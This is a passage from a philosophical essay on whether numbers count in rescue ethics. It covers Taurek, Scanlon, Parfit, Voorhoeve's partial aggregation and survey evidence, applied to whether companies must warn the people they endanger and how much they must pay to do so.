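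The total number of deaths still appears in this argument, as part of what the owner gives up. Zhang thinks contractualists may use the total this way, because they need only deny that a larger total *by itself* makes an act wrong. The argument does more to help Scanlon than to refute Taurek, who wouldn't accept it because he doesn't think two deaths are a greater loss than one.

### Improving one person's chances

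Zach Barnett's *Save the Five* starts from the premise, which Taurek might accept, that we ought to improve somebody's odds of living when we can do so without changing anybody else's prospects.

Six people each have a different number from 1 to 6. Someone rolled a die yesterday, and the person whose number came up will be stranded on a small island, while the other five will be stranded on a large one. The rescuers must decide now where to send their only ship, without knowing the result of the roll.

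Alex, one of the six people, has the number 1. One button will save him if the die showed a 1, and another will save him if it showed anything else. The rescuers should obviously press the second, which gives him a five-in-six chance instead of a one-in-six chance. If they choose between two such buttons for each of the six people at once, there are 64 possible combinations. Any combination that gives somebody the worse chance can be changed to give that person the better chance without affecting anyone else's. The premise therefore rules out every combination except the one that gives all six people a five-in-six chance. That combination has the same effect as sending the ship to the large island.

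Nobody has added up any lives, and the rescuers can tell each person that they chose what was most likely to save her. This is the kind of justification contractualists look for. Giving one person the worse chance would create a one-in-six chance that all six survived (otherwise only four would), and some contractualist theories of risk support doing so. But it would make that person's prospects much worse for nobody else's benefit.

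In Taurek's own case, the owner knows which patient is David, and giving the drug to the five leaves him no chance. A follower of Taurek can therefore accept the argument about the die and still toss a coin between David and the five. Barnett asks what the rescuers would have to learn about the people on the islands to lose their duty to save the five. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order can hardly matter, and first names and photographs don't seem to matter much more. The most promising answer is that they would need to know a good deal about each person's life, but rescuers seldom know that much about strangers. Taurek's view would then apply only to people whom we know well and don't especially care about.

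Barnett assumes that only the rescuers' knowledge counts. A contractualist might reply that the endangered people's knowledge matters too, as it did for the speakers of the smallest language in the emergency alert case. Even so, Barnett's argument strongly supports counting people whenever nobody knows who will be in which group.

### Parfit's advice to contractualists

Comparing people in pairs can also produce a circular ranking. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka describes four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and three pills that could help them. Three of the people would each recover both arms with one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth would recover one arm with one pill, both arms with two, and both arms and a leg with three.

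| Pills for the three | Pills for the fourth person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Three people recover both arms |
| 2 | 1 | Two recover both arms; the fourth recovers one arm |
| 1 | 2 | One recovers both arms; the fourth recovers both arms |
| 0 | 3 | The fourth recovers both arms and a leg |

Each row seems better than the one below it, because moving a pill down the table takes two limbs from one person to give one limb to another. But the last row also seems better than the first, because the fourth person stands to gain three limbs there and nobody else stands to gain more than two. Otsuka notes that this cycle threatens Scanlon's view as well as Taurek's.

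Kirsten Meyer replies that all four people are equally badly off and every benefit is substantial, so pairwise comparison shouldn't rank the options at all. Cohen, in *Don’t Count on Taurek*, answers with a case in which two people are falling into volcanoes and one would suffer much more than the other. Both harms are very serious, but surely we should prevent the worse one.

A contractualist could instead compare all four options together and choose one whose strongest objection is as weak as possible. This stops the circle, but it rules out giving a pill to each of the three, because the fourth person could have had three more limbs. If the only options were the first two rows, the same method would favour the first, so its verdict on those two would depend on whether the last row was also available. Chapman compares pairwise comparison to "minimax regret", a rule for choosing under uncertainty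 long known to produce this kind of inconsistency.

In *Justifiability to each person* (2003), Parfit argued that contractualists could avoid much of this trouble by dropping the individualist restriction. He objected partly that the restriction pushes them towards giving everyone an equal chance, even when more people would die as a result. It can also favour a large benefit to one person over smaller benefits to many people who are worse off and need them more urgently.

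Parfit gives a simple example in *Responses* (2017). Doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or give each of a thousand other people five more years. The person who could gain twenty years has the strongest single objection to not being helped. Parfit argues that the thousand could still reasonably reject a principle that favoured him. Under that principle they would lose 5,000 years of life in total, though none of them would lose more than five. Their case is even stronger if they would otherwise die at thirty and he at sixty.

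Parfit thinks utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits are distributed, not by adding them up. Contractualists could let people object as members of a group and still give priority to those who are worse off. They would still ask what each person could reasonably reject, so their theory would differ from utilitarianism.

This gives a better answer about the doctors than strict pairwise comparison does, but a less secure one about Jones. Priority for the worse off makes his agony count for more than a viewer's annoyance, but unless that priority is unlimited, a large enough audience will outweigh him, so Parfit would need some further reason to disregard the viewers.

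### What tie-breaking does for a warning

If Company B's warning burdens nobody, a single person's claim is enough and B needs no tie-breaker. Suppose instead that the warning would burden an astronaut on a space station, who is safe from the event that B might cause. If B issues the warning, ground staff will abandon their posts in alarm, and she will face a 1% risk of death. Everyone on Earth faces the same risk if B keeps quiet.

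Taurek could let B toss a coin. Kamm and Scanlon would set the astronaut's claim against that of one person on Earth, which leaves the claims of 7,999,999,999 people unopposed, and conclude that B must warn. But one extra person would have been enough, so B would have the same duty, for the same reason, if it endangered only two people. Each of those two would have as strong a complaint as each of the 8 billion.

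Now suppose the warning is certain to kill the astronaut. If we measure claims by the risk to each person beforehand, hers is far stronger than anyone else's, so there is no tie to break. Under strict pairwise comparison, B should then keep quiet for her sake, even though 80 million deaths are expected if B does. The same problem arises if the warning imposes a heavy loss on a person at the company, since the tie-breaker can't combine weaker claims to match a stronger one.

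Zhang's argument comes closer to supporting the warning. By keeping quiet, B would give up 80 million expected lives for the astronaut while refusing to give up her one life for a claim about a hundredth as strong as hers. If a 1% risk of death is serious enough to count against a certain death, every person on Earth can complain that this is wildly out of proportion. But each person would be complaining about how little B cared about that person's own life, and there would still be 8 billion separate complaints.

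## Can many small losses outweigh one person's claim to be warned?

B's warning would have killed the astronaut, but most people whom a warning harms lose much less than their lives. A company that warns about a fault in a popular app may have to switch off a feature that its users like. If it withdraws a product, people who work for its suppliers may lose their jobs, and if the product is a medical scanner, patients may wait months longer for treatment. All these losses fall on third parties. (What shareholders must put up with is a separate question.)

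Suppose a woman of twenty-five will certainly die unless a company issues a warning, and issuing it would take a minor convenience from two billion users. *Full aggregation* is the view that enough small harms can always outweigh a large one. If losing the convenience is as bad for each user as losing one minute of healthy life, the users would lose about 3,800 years in total, while the woman would lose perhaps sixty. Under full aggregation, the company should therefore keep quiet and let her die.

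Giving extra weight to the badly off isn't enough to make her claim outweigh the users' losses, just as it couldn't guarantee that rescuers would free Jones from the television equipment. A Norwegian proposal for health spending, which Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) describe, would triple the weight of her sixty years, but the users' combined loss would still be about twenty times as large.

Most people would find it appalling to let her die for this. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, thinks the same about letting an unconscious man die on a railway track when a bystander could save him only by delaying a train, however many passengers it carries. Curran doesn't have to claim that the death is worse than all the delays put together, because it might be wrong to let the man die even if the delays are worse in total.

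### Benefits too small to count

Kamm's explanation is that some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when other people have much more at stake. She calls this the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which Tomlin (2017) discusses in *On limited aggregation*. Her best-known example is Sore Throat, which Kneer and Viehoff also use in *Partial Aggregation*. A and B have a fatal illness, and there is enough medicine to save only one of them. If B gets it, a little will be left over to cure C's sore throat, which would otherwise last a week. Kamm thinks the chance to cure C is no reason to deny A an equal chance of living.

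Her reason is that letting C's sore throat settle the matter would show A too little respect, because it fails to take seriously what A stands to lose. The sore throat still matters in other settings, and if the leftover medicine would otherwise go to waste, C should have it. Similarly, the users' convenience is a good reason for the company not to switch off the feature on a whim, but it isn't a reason to let the woman die.

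Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this kind of thinking into a procedure, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose well-being depends on the choice.
2. Treat claims as competing if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. Measure the strength of each claim by how much the person would gain from help and how badly off she would be without it.
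4. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it. If it is too weak by comparison, set it aside as irrelevant.
5. Add up the remaining claims according to their strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

This is a form of *partial aggregation*, the view that lesser claims can be added together only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Step 4 excludes the claims of all two billion users, so the company must warn the woman, and the same would be true if there were two trillion users.

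Suppose that the users lose nothing, but the warning makes hospitals stop using a scanner, and ten patients of the woman's age die while they wait. All eleven claims are equally strong, so step 4 removes none, and the ten patients' claims together outweigh the woman's. If the delay instead left a thousand patients paraplegic, Voorhoeve would count their claims too, because he thinks paraplegia is close enough to death to be relevant.

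| What the warning does to others | Full aggregation | Partial aggregation | No aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two billion users lose a minor convenience | Keep quiet | Warn | Warn |
| A thousand patients become paraplegic | Keep quiet | Keep quiet, if a thousand are enough | Warn |
| Ten patients die | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | A tie |

Someone who rejects aggregation can still break the tie in the last row with Kamm's or Scanlon's argument for saving the larger group. The company's part in creating the danger may also matter. Tomlin points out that a person who would prevent many headaches rather than one death need not think that we may kill someone to prevent the headaches. A company that stays silent about its own dangerous product is closer to killing than a silent bystander is, which gives the woman a further complaint against silence. That complaint is weaker against the ten patients'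 claims, because their deaths would also result from something the company did.

Refusing to add up harms can strengthen the duty to warn, as the first row of the table shows. Full aggregation lets a company sacrifice the woman to a large enough public, whereas both rival views protect her. A company with billions of customers can nearly always find some small inconvenience that a warning would cause them. If it could add these up, it would have an excuse for silence whenever it endangered only a few people, and the excuse would get stronger as the company gained customers.

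But two billion users are never all alike. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that Voorhoeve's view implies that public health systems are wrong to treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, replies that a cold occasionally turns into a fatal lung infection, so in a large population some people have strong claims to have their colds treated. Losing a convenience can also do serious harm to a few people. If one user in a hundred million died because she had relied on the missing feature to call for help, twenty people would die, and the company would be back in the situation in the last row of the table. It would have to look for such people before dismissing the loss as minor.

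### Which losses are relevant to a death?

Voorhoeve separates relevant from irrelevant claims by asking how far a person may favor their own interests. He considers someone with a weaker claim who gives their own interests as much extra weight, and a stranger's as little weight, as morality permits. If that person could then put their own claim first, it is relevant to the stranger's, and otherwise it is irrelevant.

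Most people think that a man may spend his money on preventing his own paraplegia rather than on saving a stranger's life. He may not, however, let a stranger die to spare himself a headache. By this test, paraplegia is relevant to death but a headache isn't. None of the two billion users could decently let her die to keep the feature. So if we take up each user's point of view in turn, all of them should want the warning to go out. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, describes his view as respecting this kind of unanimity. When people aren't unanimous, he uses something like a majority vote in which stronger claims get more votes.

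The test gives no clear answer about jobs. A worker could perhaps justifiably refuse to give up her job to save a stranger if she would lose her home and never work in her field again, but probably not if she would find similar work within a month. Whether ten thousand redundancies can outweigh one death therefore depends first on how bad each redundancy is, and their number matters only if each is bad enough.

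Parfit argued, in reply to Taurek, that David's permission to save himself does not pass to a stranger. This casts some doubt on Voorhoeve's approach, which seems to let the users' and patients' permissions guide a third party. Voorhoeve uses these permissions for less than Taurek did, only to decide which claims enter the sum, and the company must still do what satisfies the greatest total. Even so, it is not obvious why a permission to favour oneself should settle which losses an impartial person adds up. The philosopher John Halstead complains that this is a device for getting the verdicts people want. Voorhoeve answers that a principle may draw some support from the verdicts it explains, as long as it also fits deeper moral ideas.

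### Three broadcasts and no winner

Partial aggregation can rank options in a circle, as pairwise comparison did with the four people and the three pills. Suppose that an emergency agency has time to broadcast only one of three warnings. The numbers come from Voorhoeve, who takes it for the sake of argument that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death:

- The life warning saves one person from death.
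- The paraplegia warning saves a thousand people from paraplegia.
- The finger warning saves a billion people from losing a finger.

The paraplegia warning beats the life warning, because a thousand paraplegias are relevant to one death and outweigh it. The finger warning beats the paraplegia warning in the same way. But the life warning beats the finger warning, because no number of lost fingers can outweigh a life. An agency that compared the warnings in pairs, dropping the loser each time, could end up with any of the three, depending on which pair it compared first.

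When all three warnings are available, Voorhoeve's procedure excludes the lost fingers because they compete with a death, so the agency should broadcast the paraplegia warning. Critics find this strange too. If the agency thought it could prevent either the paraplegias or the lost fingers, but not save the one person's life, it would prevent the lost fingers. On learning that it could also save him, it would have to switch to the paraplegia warning and still let him die, and he might wonder how this showed him any respect.

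Voorhoeve compares this with an ordinary promise. Suppose you have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker for a few months. That would be good of you, but you are free to live alone if you prefer. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you once promised that he could. You may no longer keep the room empty just for your own comfort, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker, since that does much more good. Your friend's request rules out one option even if you turn him down, and the dying person's claim does the same.

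In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Johanna Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems that cyclic choices create for his view. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, assumes that partial aggregation is correct and accepts that it leads to cyclic preferences. Tomlin thinks cycles are a serious problem for a view about which outcomes are better, but much less of one for a view about what we ought to choose. Even a utilitarian's choices between pairs of candidates for a prize could be cyclic if one candidate would be especially upset to lose to a particular rival. This seems right, within limits. The agency can avoid the trouble cycles cause by considering all its options together, but it will sometimes not know what they are.

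### From a death to a headache, one step at a time

Alastair Norcross uses the same structure to argue for full aggregation. In *Comparing Harms*, he imagines a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He argues that anyone who denies that headaches can outweigh a life will have trouble with a long series of comparisons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) set out the series. One death is worse than one severe mutilation, but some number of severe mutilations is surely worse than one death. Some much larger number of slightly less severe mutilations is worse still. If we keep making the harm a little milder and the number much larger, we reach sprained ankles, and then headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death.

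A defender of partial aggregation can accept every step and still reject the conclusion, because each harm is relevant to the one before it but the last is not relevant to the first. If the claim is about which outcomes are worse, this means giving up transitivity. The philosopher Larry Temkin is willing to consider that, but it is a major concession. Kamm, Scanlon and Voorhoeve concede less, because their claims are about whom to help.

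Norcross shows only that *some* number of headaches would be enough. If each step needed ten times as many people as the last, the tenth step would need ten billion, more than everyone alive. So even if his argument is sound, it may never allow a real company to keep quiet to spare people a headache. But full aggregation doesn't need the chain in the woman's case. If each user loses one minute of healthy life, about 32 million users are enough to outweigh her claim to be warned.

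Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, offers a much shorter route:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for twenty-four hours.
3. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have the headache.

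The second premise is attractive because many people would take a one-in-a-million risk to avoid a day's headache. The first relies on the five deaths we should expect among the five million. Someone who measures each person's claim by that person's own chance of dying might reject the first premise, since nobody in the large group has nearly as much at stake as the person who is certain to die. The argument therefore depends on whether its way of counting risks is right.

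### Mixed groups

In the cases so far, everyone on the same side has stood to lose the same amount. Tomlin shows that partial aggregation faces worse problems when their losses differ. He assumes that severe impairments are relevant to death and mild impairments are relevant to severe ones, but mild impairments are irrelevant to death.

Suppose a warning would save one life but leave ten other people severely impaired, and that the ten only just outweigh the one. On this view, the company should keep quiet. It then learns that the warning would also spare one person a mild impairment and inflict mild impairments on a billion others. The company must now warn, even though the new information seems to make the case for silence much stronger. The added claim to be spared a mild impairment counts because it competes only with claims against impairment, and it is enough to tip the balance. The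 billion claims don't count because they compete with a claim against death. Tomlin also considers comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side, but finds that this has unacceptable results too.

Victor Tadros responds by making irrelevance local, so that a mild impairment can't count against a death but may still count against other mild impairments. Van Gils and Tomlin developed a more precise version, which Van Gils calls sequential claims-matching. We cancel the strongest claims first, against relevant claims on the other side, and repeat this with whatever is left until only one side has any claims. In the case above, the death cancels almost all of the ten severe impairments. What remains of them, together with the billion mild impairments, easily outweighs the one mild impairment on the other side, so the company is right to keep quiet. In Bastian Steuwer's related approach,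 as Curran explains, relevant claims balance one another instead of being added up.

Joe Horton argues that no version of partial aggregation is acceptable, posing a dilemma that Hart describes in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Some versions let a losing group overtake a winning group even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims, as happened with the billion mild impairments. Other versions imply that if we combine two winning groups, and combine the two groups they defeated, the combined losers can defeat the combined winners.

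Claims-matching seems to have this second problem. Suppose that a company is considering two notices:

| | Who benefits | Who loses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | One person escapes death | A billion people become mildly impaired | Issue it |
| Second notice | Ten people escape severe impairment | One person dies | Issue it |
| Both in one bulletin | One escapes death, ten escape severe impairment | One dies, a billion become mildly impaired | Don't issue it |

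In the bulletin, the two deaths cancel out. That leaves ten severe impairments against a billion mild ones. The mild impairments are relevant to the severe ones and far outweigh them, so the company should issue each notice but not the bulletin that contains both. Yet the same people would live, die or become impaired whether the company sent the notices separately or in the bulletin.

Hart replies that Horton's dilemma is neither fatal nor a real dilemma. Horton has also argued that partial aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when people face risks and make several decisions in a row. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) shows that risk is not essential to this argument, which depends on principles about how choices at different times must fit together. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common beliefs about when people may favour themselves. Mann (2026)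 also defends the view that weaker claims can add up when they are close enough to the strongest claim. Despite these replies, the bulletin is harder to accept than the circle of three broadcasts, because here it matters how the company packages its notices. Full aggregation avoids this problem, but it means letting the woman die for a convenience.

### What do most people think?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to common sense, which public reactions sometimes reveal. In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for the state's Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care. It ranked capping teeth above treating appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal. The public was outraged, and the state abandoned the ranking.

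Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked 389 people in the United Kingdom how many people a health programme would have to cure of a lesser condition to deserve the same priority as a programme that cured 100 people of a fatal disorder. No number would be enough, said 71% of respondents when the lesser condition was a nail disease and 13% when it was paraplegia. A third of respondents gave answers that fit partial aggregation, about 12% gave answers that fit full aggregation, and another 12% always put the worst-off first. The remaining 44% fit none of these views, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and curing 100 of the fatal disorder.

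Kneer and Viehoff found stronger support in a smaller American sample. They recruited 127 people online and kept the 77 who passed their checks. The participants advised a hospital manager who could treat ten patients with fatal appendicitis or a larger number with something less serious. When the lesser condition was a small cyst that hurts about once a month, 94% said that no number of patients would be enough, and 68% said the same about a benign brain tumour that causes constant headaches. Overall, 58% gave partially aggregative answers, 39% refused to aggregate in any comparison, and 3% always aggregated.

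The question's wording seems to affect how people answer. In a 1996 study by Peter Ubel and colleagues, 42 students said how many cysts would have to be cured to "equal the benefit" of saving ten lives, and only about 40% answered that no number would. Voorhoeve notes that someone could think curing enough cysts does more good in total and still think it wrong to cure them instead of saving the lives.

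Kneer and Viehoff also tested a version of Sore Throat on 109 people. Sally can save one of two women with snakebites, and if she saves Ms Jones she can also give Mr Jones an aspirin for a mild headache. Most participants (55%) said that she should toss a coin. When Mr Jones would otherwise have a mild headache about once a week permanently, only 22% favored a coin toss, and 67% said Sally should save Ms Jones. These results support Kamm and count against claims-matching. Under claims-matching, the headache would decide who lives, because it is the only claim left once the two women's claims cancel out.

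### Can anyone picture two billion people?

People may say that no number of headaches outweighs a death only because they can't grasp large numbers. Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. Voorhoeve considers whether this could explain the survey answers. If each extra headache adds less to our sense of how bad things are, and that sense has an upper limit, a death may always feel worse. The judgment would then be a mistake, because the last person's headache hurts as much as the first person's.

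The evidence for such a ceiling is thin. Kindergartners and members of Amazonian tribes without formal schooling put the number 3 in the middle of a line from 0 to 10, as if the step from 0 to 3 were as big as the step from 3 to 10. But American fourth-graders put it about where it belongs, so education seems to correct the error. Voorhoeve adds that an untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and logarithms have no upper limit.

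Someone who judged numbers on a logarithmic scale might never find enough headaches on Earth to outweigh a death, even though her scale had no ceiling. On such a scale, two billion is only about nine times as large as ten.

Voorhoeve proposed two tests of whether people really reason as his theory says. One is whether their choices between pairs of options form a cycle, which a mere ceiling on felt value could not produce. The other is whether the harms they refuse to add up against a life are those they think a person must suffer to save one. Kneer and Viehoff tried the second test with 138 people. About 66% said that no number of severed fingers could outweigh a life. Participants were also asked what they would be morally required to suffer to rescue a stranger from a burning building. Among those who had refused to add up fingers, 41% said they would not be required to lose even one.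 On Voorhoeve's account, that should make losing a finger a harm that can be added up against a life. The result is some evidence that most people don't reach their answers through his reasoning, though Kneer and Viehoff don't think it refutes his theory, which concerns what is permissible and not what people believe is permissible.

Intuitions about billions therefore deserve less trust than the lopsided percentages suggest. In the woman's case, full and partial aggregation agree until there are about 32 million users, and they disagree only where nobody can picture the numbers. Kamm's argument from respect doesn't depend on picturing them, because it requires us only to compare one user's convenience with one woman's life. Norcross and Horton dispute whether that is the right comparison, and a survey can't settle the question.

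Poor number sense could also lead people to underrate a danger. If they sense numbers on a logarithmic scale, the 8 billion people whom Company B endangers would seem only about 1.4 times as many as 8 million.

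## Must a company bear a greater cost to warn more people?

Suppose a warning harms no users, patients or workers, and only the company pays for it. The company's only excuse for silence is then its agent-relative permission to give its own interests extra weight. How much that permission excuses may depend on how many people are at risk.

### What the rescuer stands to lose

*The Rules of Rescue* (Pummer 2023) starts from small invented cases. In Costless Rescue, a stranger will die unless you save him, and you can do so without giving anything up, so you must save him. In Costly Rescue, you can save him only by giving up something like your legs, and you may refuse. Muñoz's review of the book adds Harmful Rescue, in which you can save him only by crushing an unwilling third person's legs, and you must refuse.

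Somebody's legs are at stake in both of the last two cases, but you may go ahead only in Costly Rescue, where the legs are your own. Pummer explains this by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A *requiring reason* counts in favour of an act and tends to make it obligatory, as the stranger's need does. A *permitting reason* only prevents requiring reasons from creating an obligation, without counting in favour of any act. Your own losses give you permitting reasons, so they can make a rescue optional but can't make it wrong. Muñoz thinks this is essentially right, but he asks why a loss to oneself should have the odd effect of cancelling the obligation to save the stranger while leaving the rescue the better thing to do.

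When more people need help, there are more requiring reasons to help them, and Pummer thinks these reasons combine. But losing your legs is equally bad for you whether it saves one stranger or a thousand. So on his account, a cost that excuses you from saving one person may not excuse you from saving many.

The number of people you can save also matters once you have decided to make a sacrifice. Suppose you can save either one stranger or two, at the same great sacrifice to yourself. Pummer thinks you may save nobody, but that it would be wrong to save only one. The sacrifice gives you a permitting reason to do nothing, but no reason to save one rather than two, since both rescues require the same sacrifice. Parfit made a similar point about Fried's umbrella.

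Awkwardly, if saving one person is wrong and saving nobody isn't, someone who is unwilling to save two seems to do better by saving nobody. Pummer answers that saving only one is permissible *given* that you aren't going to save both, and that it can even deserve praise. If a company spends $1 billion on a warning in English when the same money would have paid for one in every language, it acts wrongly, but nobody should tell it that it ought to have issued no warning.

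Pummer compares permitting reasons to a breakwater that holds back a tide of requiring reasons. To know whether a company may keep its $1 billion, we need some idea of how strong its permitting reasons are.

### Three rules for what a company must pay

Any rule about how much a company must spend to warn people needs a way to convert risk into money. Regulators use the *value of a statistical life*, which is roughly what a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $13 million, which is close to what American agencies have used in recent years. At that value, sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $130,000, although this extrapolates from much smaller risks.

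By this standard, Company A's warning costs $100 billion per expected death averted, which is about 7,700 times too expensive. Company B's costs $12.50 per expected death averted, about a millionth of what a regulator would think worth paying. A regulator who looked only at these figures would want a $1 billion warning once about 7,700 people faced the 1% risk.

But the value of a statistical life reflects what people would pay for their own safety, and a company may not have to lose as much for the safety of others. Suppose that it may count its own losses at ten times their impartial weight, the figure that Scheffler offered as an example. It must then pay up to $13,000 to remove a 1% risk from one person. The amount for larger numbers depends on which rule we adopt:

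| Rule | The most A must pay | The most B must pay |
|---|---|---|
| The limit rises in proportion to the number at risk | $13,000 | $104 trillion |
| The limit rises in proportion, up to half of what the company is worth | $13,000 | Half of what B is worth |
| The limit stays the same, however many are at risk | $13,000 | $13,000 |

All three rules permit A not to warn. The proportional rule requires a $1 billion warning once about 77,000 people are at risk, so B must clearly pay for one. But the rule would also require B to pay up to $104 trillion, which is most of what the world economy produces in a year. That may be acceptable for a company, but a proportional rule is much harsher for a person, because someone who may count her own life as worth ten others would have to die to save eleven strangers.

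The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the permission gets stronger as the loss gets bigger. You might have to put up with a headache if others would gain five times what you lose, but give up your legs or your life only if they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. If losing $1 billion would cripple a company, and it could therefore give that loss thirty times its impartial weight, the warning would become obligatory at about 230,000 people. This would matter a great deal to a company that endangered one city, but it wouldn't help B.

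A ceiling on what a company must sacrifice is most plausible for losses like being tortured to death, which bankruptcy does not much resemble. Ceilings also produce strange results just above the limit. If the most a company must pay is $1 billion, it has to pay $1 billion to protect 77,000 people but may refuse to pay $1.01 billion to protect 8 billion people. A ceiling at half of the company's worth would excuse B entirely if B were worth $1.5 billion but require the warning if B were worth $3 billion.

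The flat rule follows from a literal reading of Scanlon's Rescue Principle, and it lets B keep quiet even though 80 million deaths are expected. It also treats two ways of spending the same money differently. Suppose B can't make a broadcast and has to write to everyone, at 12.5 cents a letter. Each person can demand a letter, since 12.5 cents is far below $13,000, so B must send all 8 billion letters and spend $1 billion. But if B could reach everyone more quickly with a single $1 billion broadcast, nobody could demand it, and B could refuse to pay for it.

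### When small costs pile up

B might reply that it can add up the postage. People have made the same reply about giving to charity. In the philosopher Peter Singer's famous example, you can save a child from drowning in a pond by getting your clothes dirty, and almost everyone thinks you must. But there is always another person you could save at a small cost. *Extremists* about the duty to help conclude that morality demands nearly everything we have. *Moderates* think it demands much less, and extremists accuse them of abandoning the child in the pond.

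Moderates can answer that the judgment about the pond concerns a single rescue. It doesn't follow that you must make every rescue that requires little sacrifice, because the total sacrifice can affect what you must do in each case. A film star should probably pose for a photograph now and then, but she doesn't have to spend her life posing for everyone who asks.

The sacrifices you make to save drowning children all come out of one life, so they should be added up. An extremist will ask why you should let the next child drown because you have already saved others, when saving them did nothing for her. But the word "next" makes it sound as if your sacrifices started afresh with each child. Adding them up doesn't ignore the differences between people, because the same person makes all the sacrifices. Someone who accepts the individualist restriction can therefore use this argument.

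The argument shows that moderates are consistent, but not how much they must give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a fixed ratio can't set a limit over time. If the good done by each rescue is ten times your sacrifice, the same is true of the whole series, so you must keep going. The ratio has to rise as your total sacrifice grows, which is roughly what Pummer proposes. Even with a rising ratio, someone who has already given a great deal should get her clothes dirty to save a life.

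Combined with the flat rule, however, this argument lets B stop far too soon. If the most that B must lose for any one person's sake is $13,000, and B may add up its postage, it can stop after 104,000 letters. That would leave the other 7,999,896,000 people unwarned, and almost all of the 80 million expected deaths would remain. Pummer avoids this result because he lets the reasons on both sides accumulate, rather than adding up only the company's costs and not the claims against it.

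### One billion-dollar loss or a million small ones

Strict pairwise comparison doesn't need an exchange rate for whole populations. For both A and B, the strongest individual claim against silence is a 1% risk of death, so if the losses on the other side are the same, the verdict must be the same. But those losses can be described in two ways.

If we count the company as one loser, it stands to lose $1 billion. That is a much bigger loss than a 1% risk of death, at least if we take the company's losses as seriously as a person's, so both companies may keep quiet. This is a sensible result for A, but it also means that B may accept 80 million expected deaths to save $12.50 per death.

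But a company's costs fall on its owners. Suppose each company has a million shareholders and the warning costs each of them $1,000. Most people would much rather lose $1,000 than face a 1% risk of death, so both companies may have to warn. This would explain B's duty, but A may have to spend $1 billion to protect one person who would probably be fine without the warning. In one of Pummer's examples, a $3,000 donation to a malaria charity saves a life. At that price, $1 billion could save more than 330,000 people.

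The duty would also depend, oddly, on who owns the shares. If one woman owned all of A and the expense would ruin her, A would not have to warn the man. But if she sold her shares to a million strangers, A would have to warn him about the same danger. A company with many owners could therefore escape the duty by buying back most of their shares.

Dollar amounts can mislead here too, because what matters is how a loss affects each owner's life. A founder with a fortune of $100 billion might hardly notice losing $1 billion, while a pensioner might have to go without heating after losing $1,000. Pairwise comparison could therefore require A to bear a greater cost if one very rich person owned it than if a million poor people did.

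A contractualist might reply that we should assess principles rather than the cost of a single warning. A shareholder who owned part of a hundred companies could lose most of her savings if each of them had to spend $1 billion whenever it put one person at a 1% risk. Her objection might be strong enough to excuse A. But if the principle doesn't depend on how many people are endangered, it excuses B as well. The contractualist could instead propose that companies must spend this much only when they endanger a great many people. Most of us would benefit from that principle, since any of us is far more likely to be among B's 8 billion than to be the one person A endangers. But the man A endangers may already know that he is that person, and he then has the same complaint as Taurek's islanders in the south.

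Theories that add up claims give more stable results:

| View | A, one large loss | B, one large loss | A, a million losses of $1,000 | B, a million losses of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | May keep quiet | May keep quiet | May have to warn | May have to warn |
| Partial aggregation | May keep quiet | Must warn | Depends on whether $1,000 is relevant | Must warn |
| Full aggregation | May keep quiet | Must warn | May keep quiet | Must warn |

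Full aggregation adds up the shareholders' losses, so dividing the cost among them makes little difference, though people usually suffer less in total when a loss is spread thinly. A's warning is a very bad deal for everyone except one man. B may refuse to warn only if it may give its own losses more than a million times their impartial weight, and nobody defends a permission that strong.

Partial aggregation also implies that B must pay, on either description of the cost. A 1% risk of death is serious enough to be relevant even to one owner's financial ruin, and 8 billion such risks far outweigh it. It is less clear what partial aggregation requires of A if the cost is divided among shareholders. Following Voorhoeve, we would have to ask whether a shareholder may spend $1,000 on herself when she could use it to remove a stranger's 1% risk of death. Many people would say she may, since they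 make a similar choice when they pay for a holiday. If she may, a million such losses can be added up, and they outweigh the man's claim. If she may not, the losses are irrelevant, and A must pay however many shareholders it has. Partial aggregation would then have the same difficulty with A as pairwise comparison.

### Can a company have permissions of its own?

People have agent-relative permissions for reasons that don't obviously apply to companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several. Scheffler grounds these permissions in each person's point of view, from which their own projects matter more than they do to the world at large. Others argue that if we had to give up our bodies, time and resources whenever somebody else would gain slightly more, they would not really be ours, or that we would matter only as means to the general good. A company has projects and resources,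 but it has no body, and it doesn't suffer when a project fails.

Silver (2018), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, argues that anyone who thinks companies are agents in their own right should also give them moral consideration beyond what we owe their members. According to Silver, earlier writers on the question had all denied this, including those who accepted corporate agency. If he is right, a company's collapse could be bad for the company as well as for its owners and staff. But we can give something moral consideration without giving it as much as we give a person. We might think it wrong to break a promise to a company and still deny that the company may put its survival before a human life.

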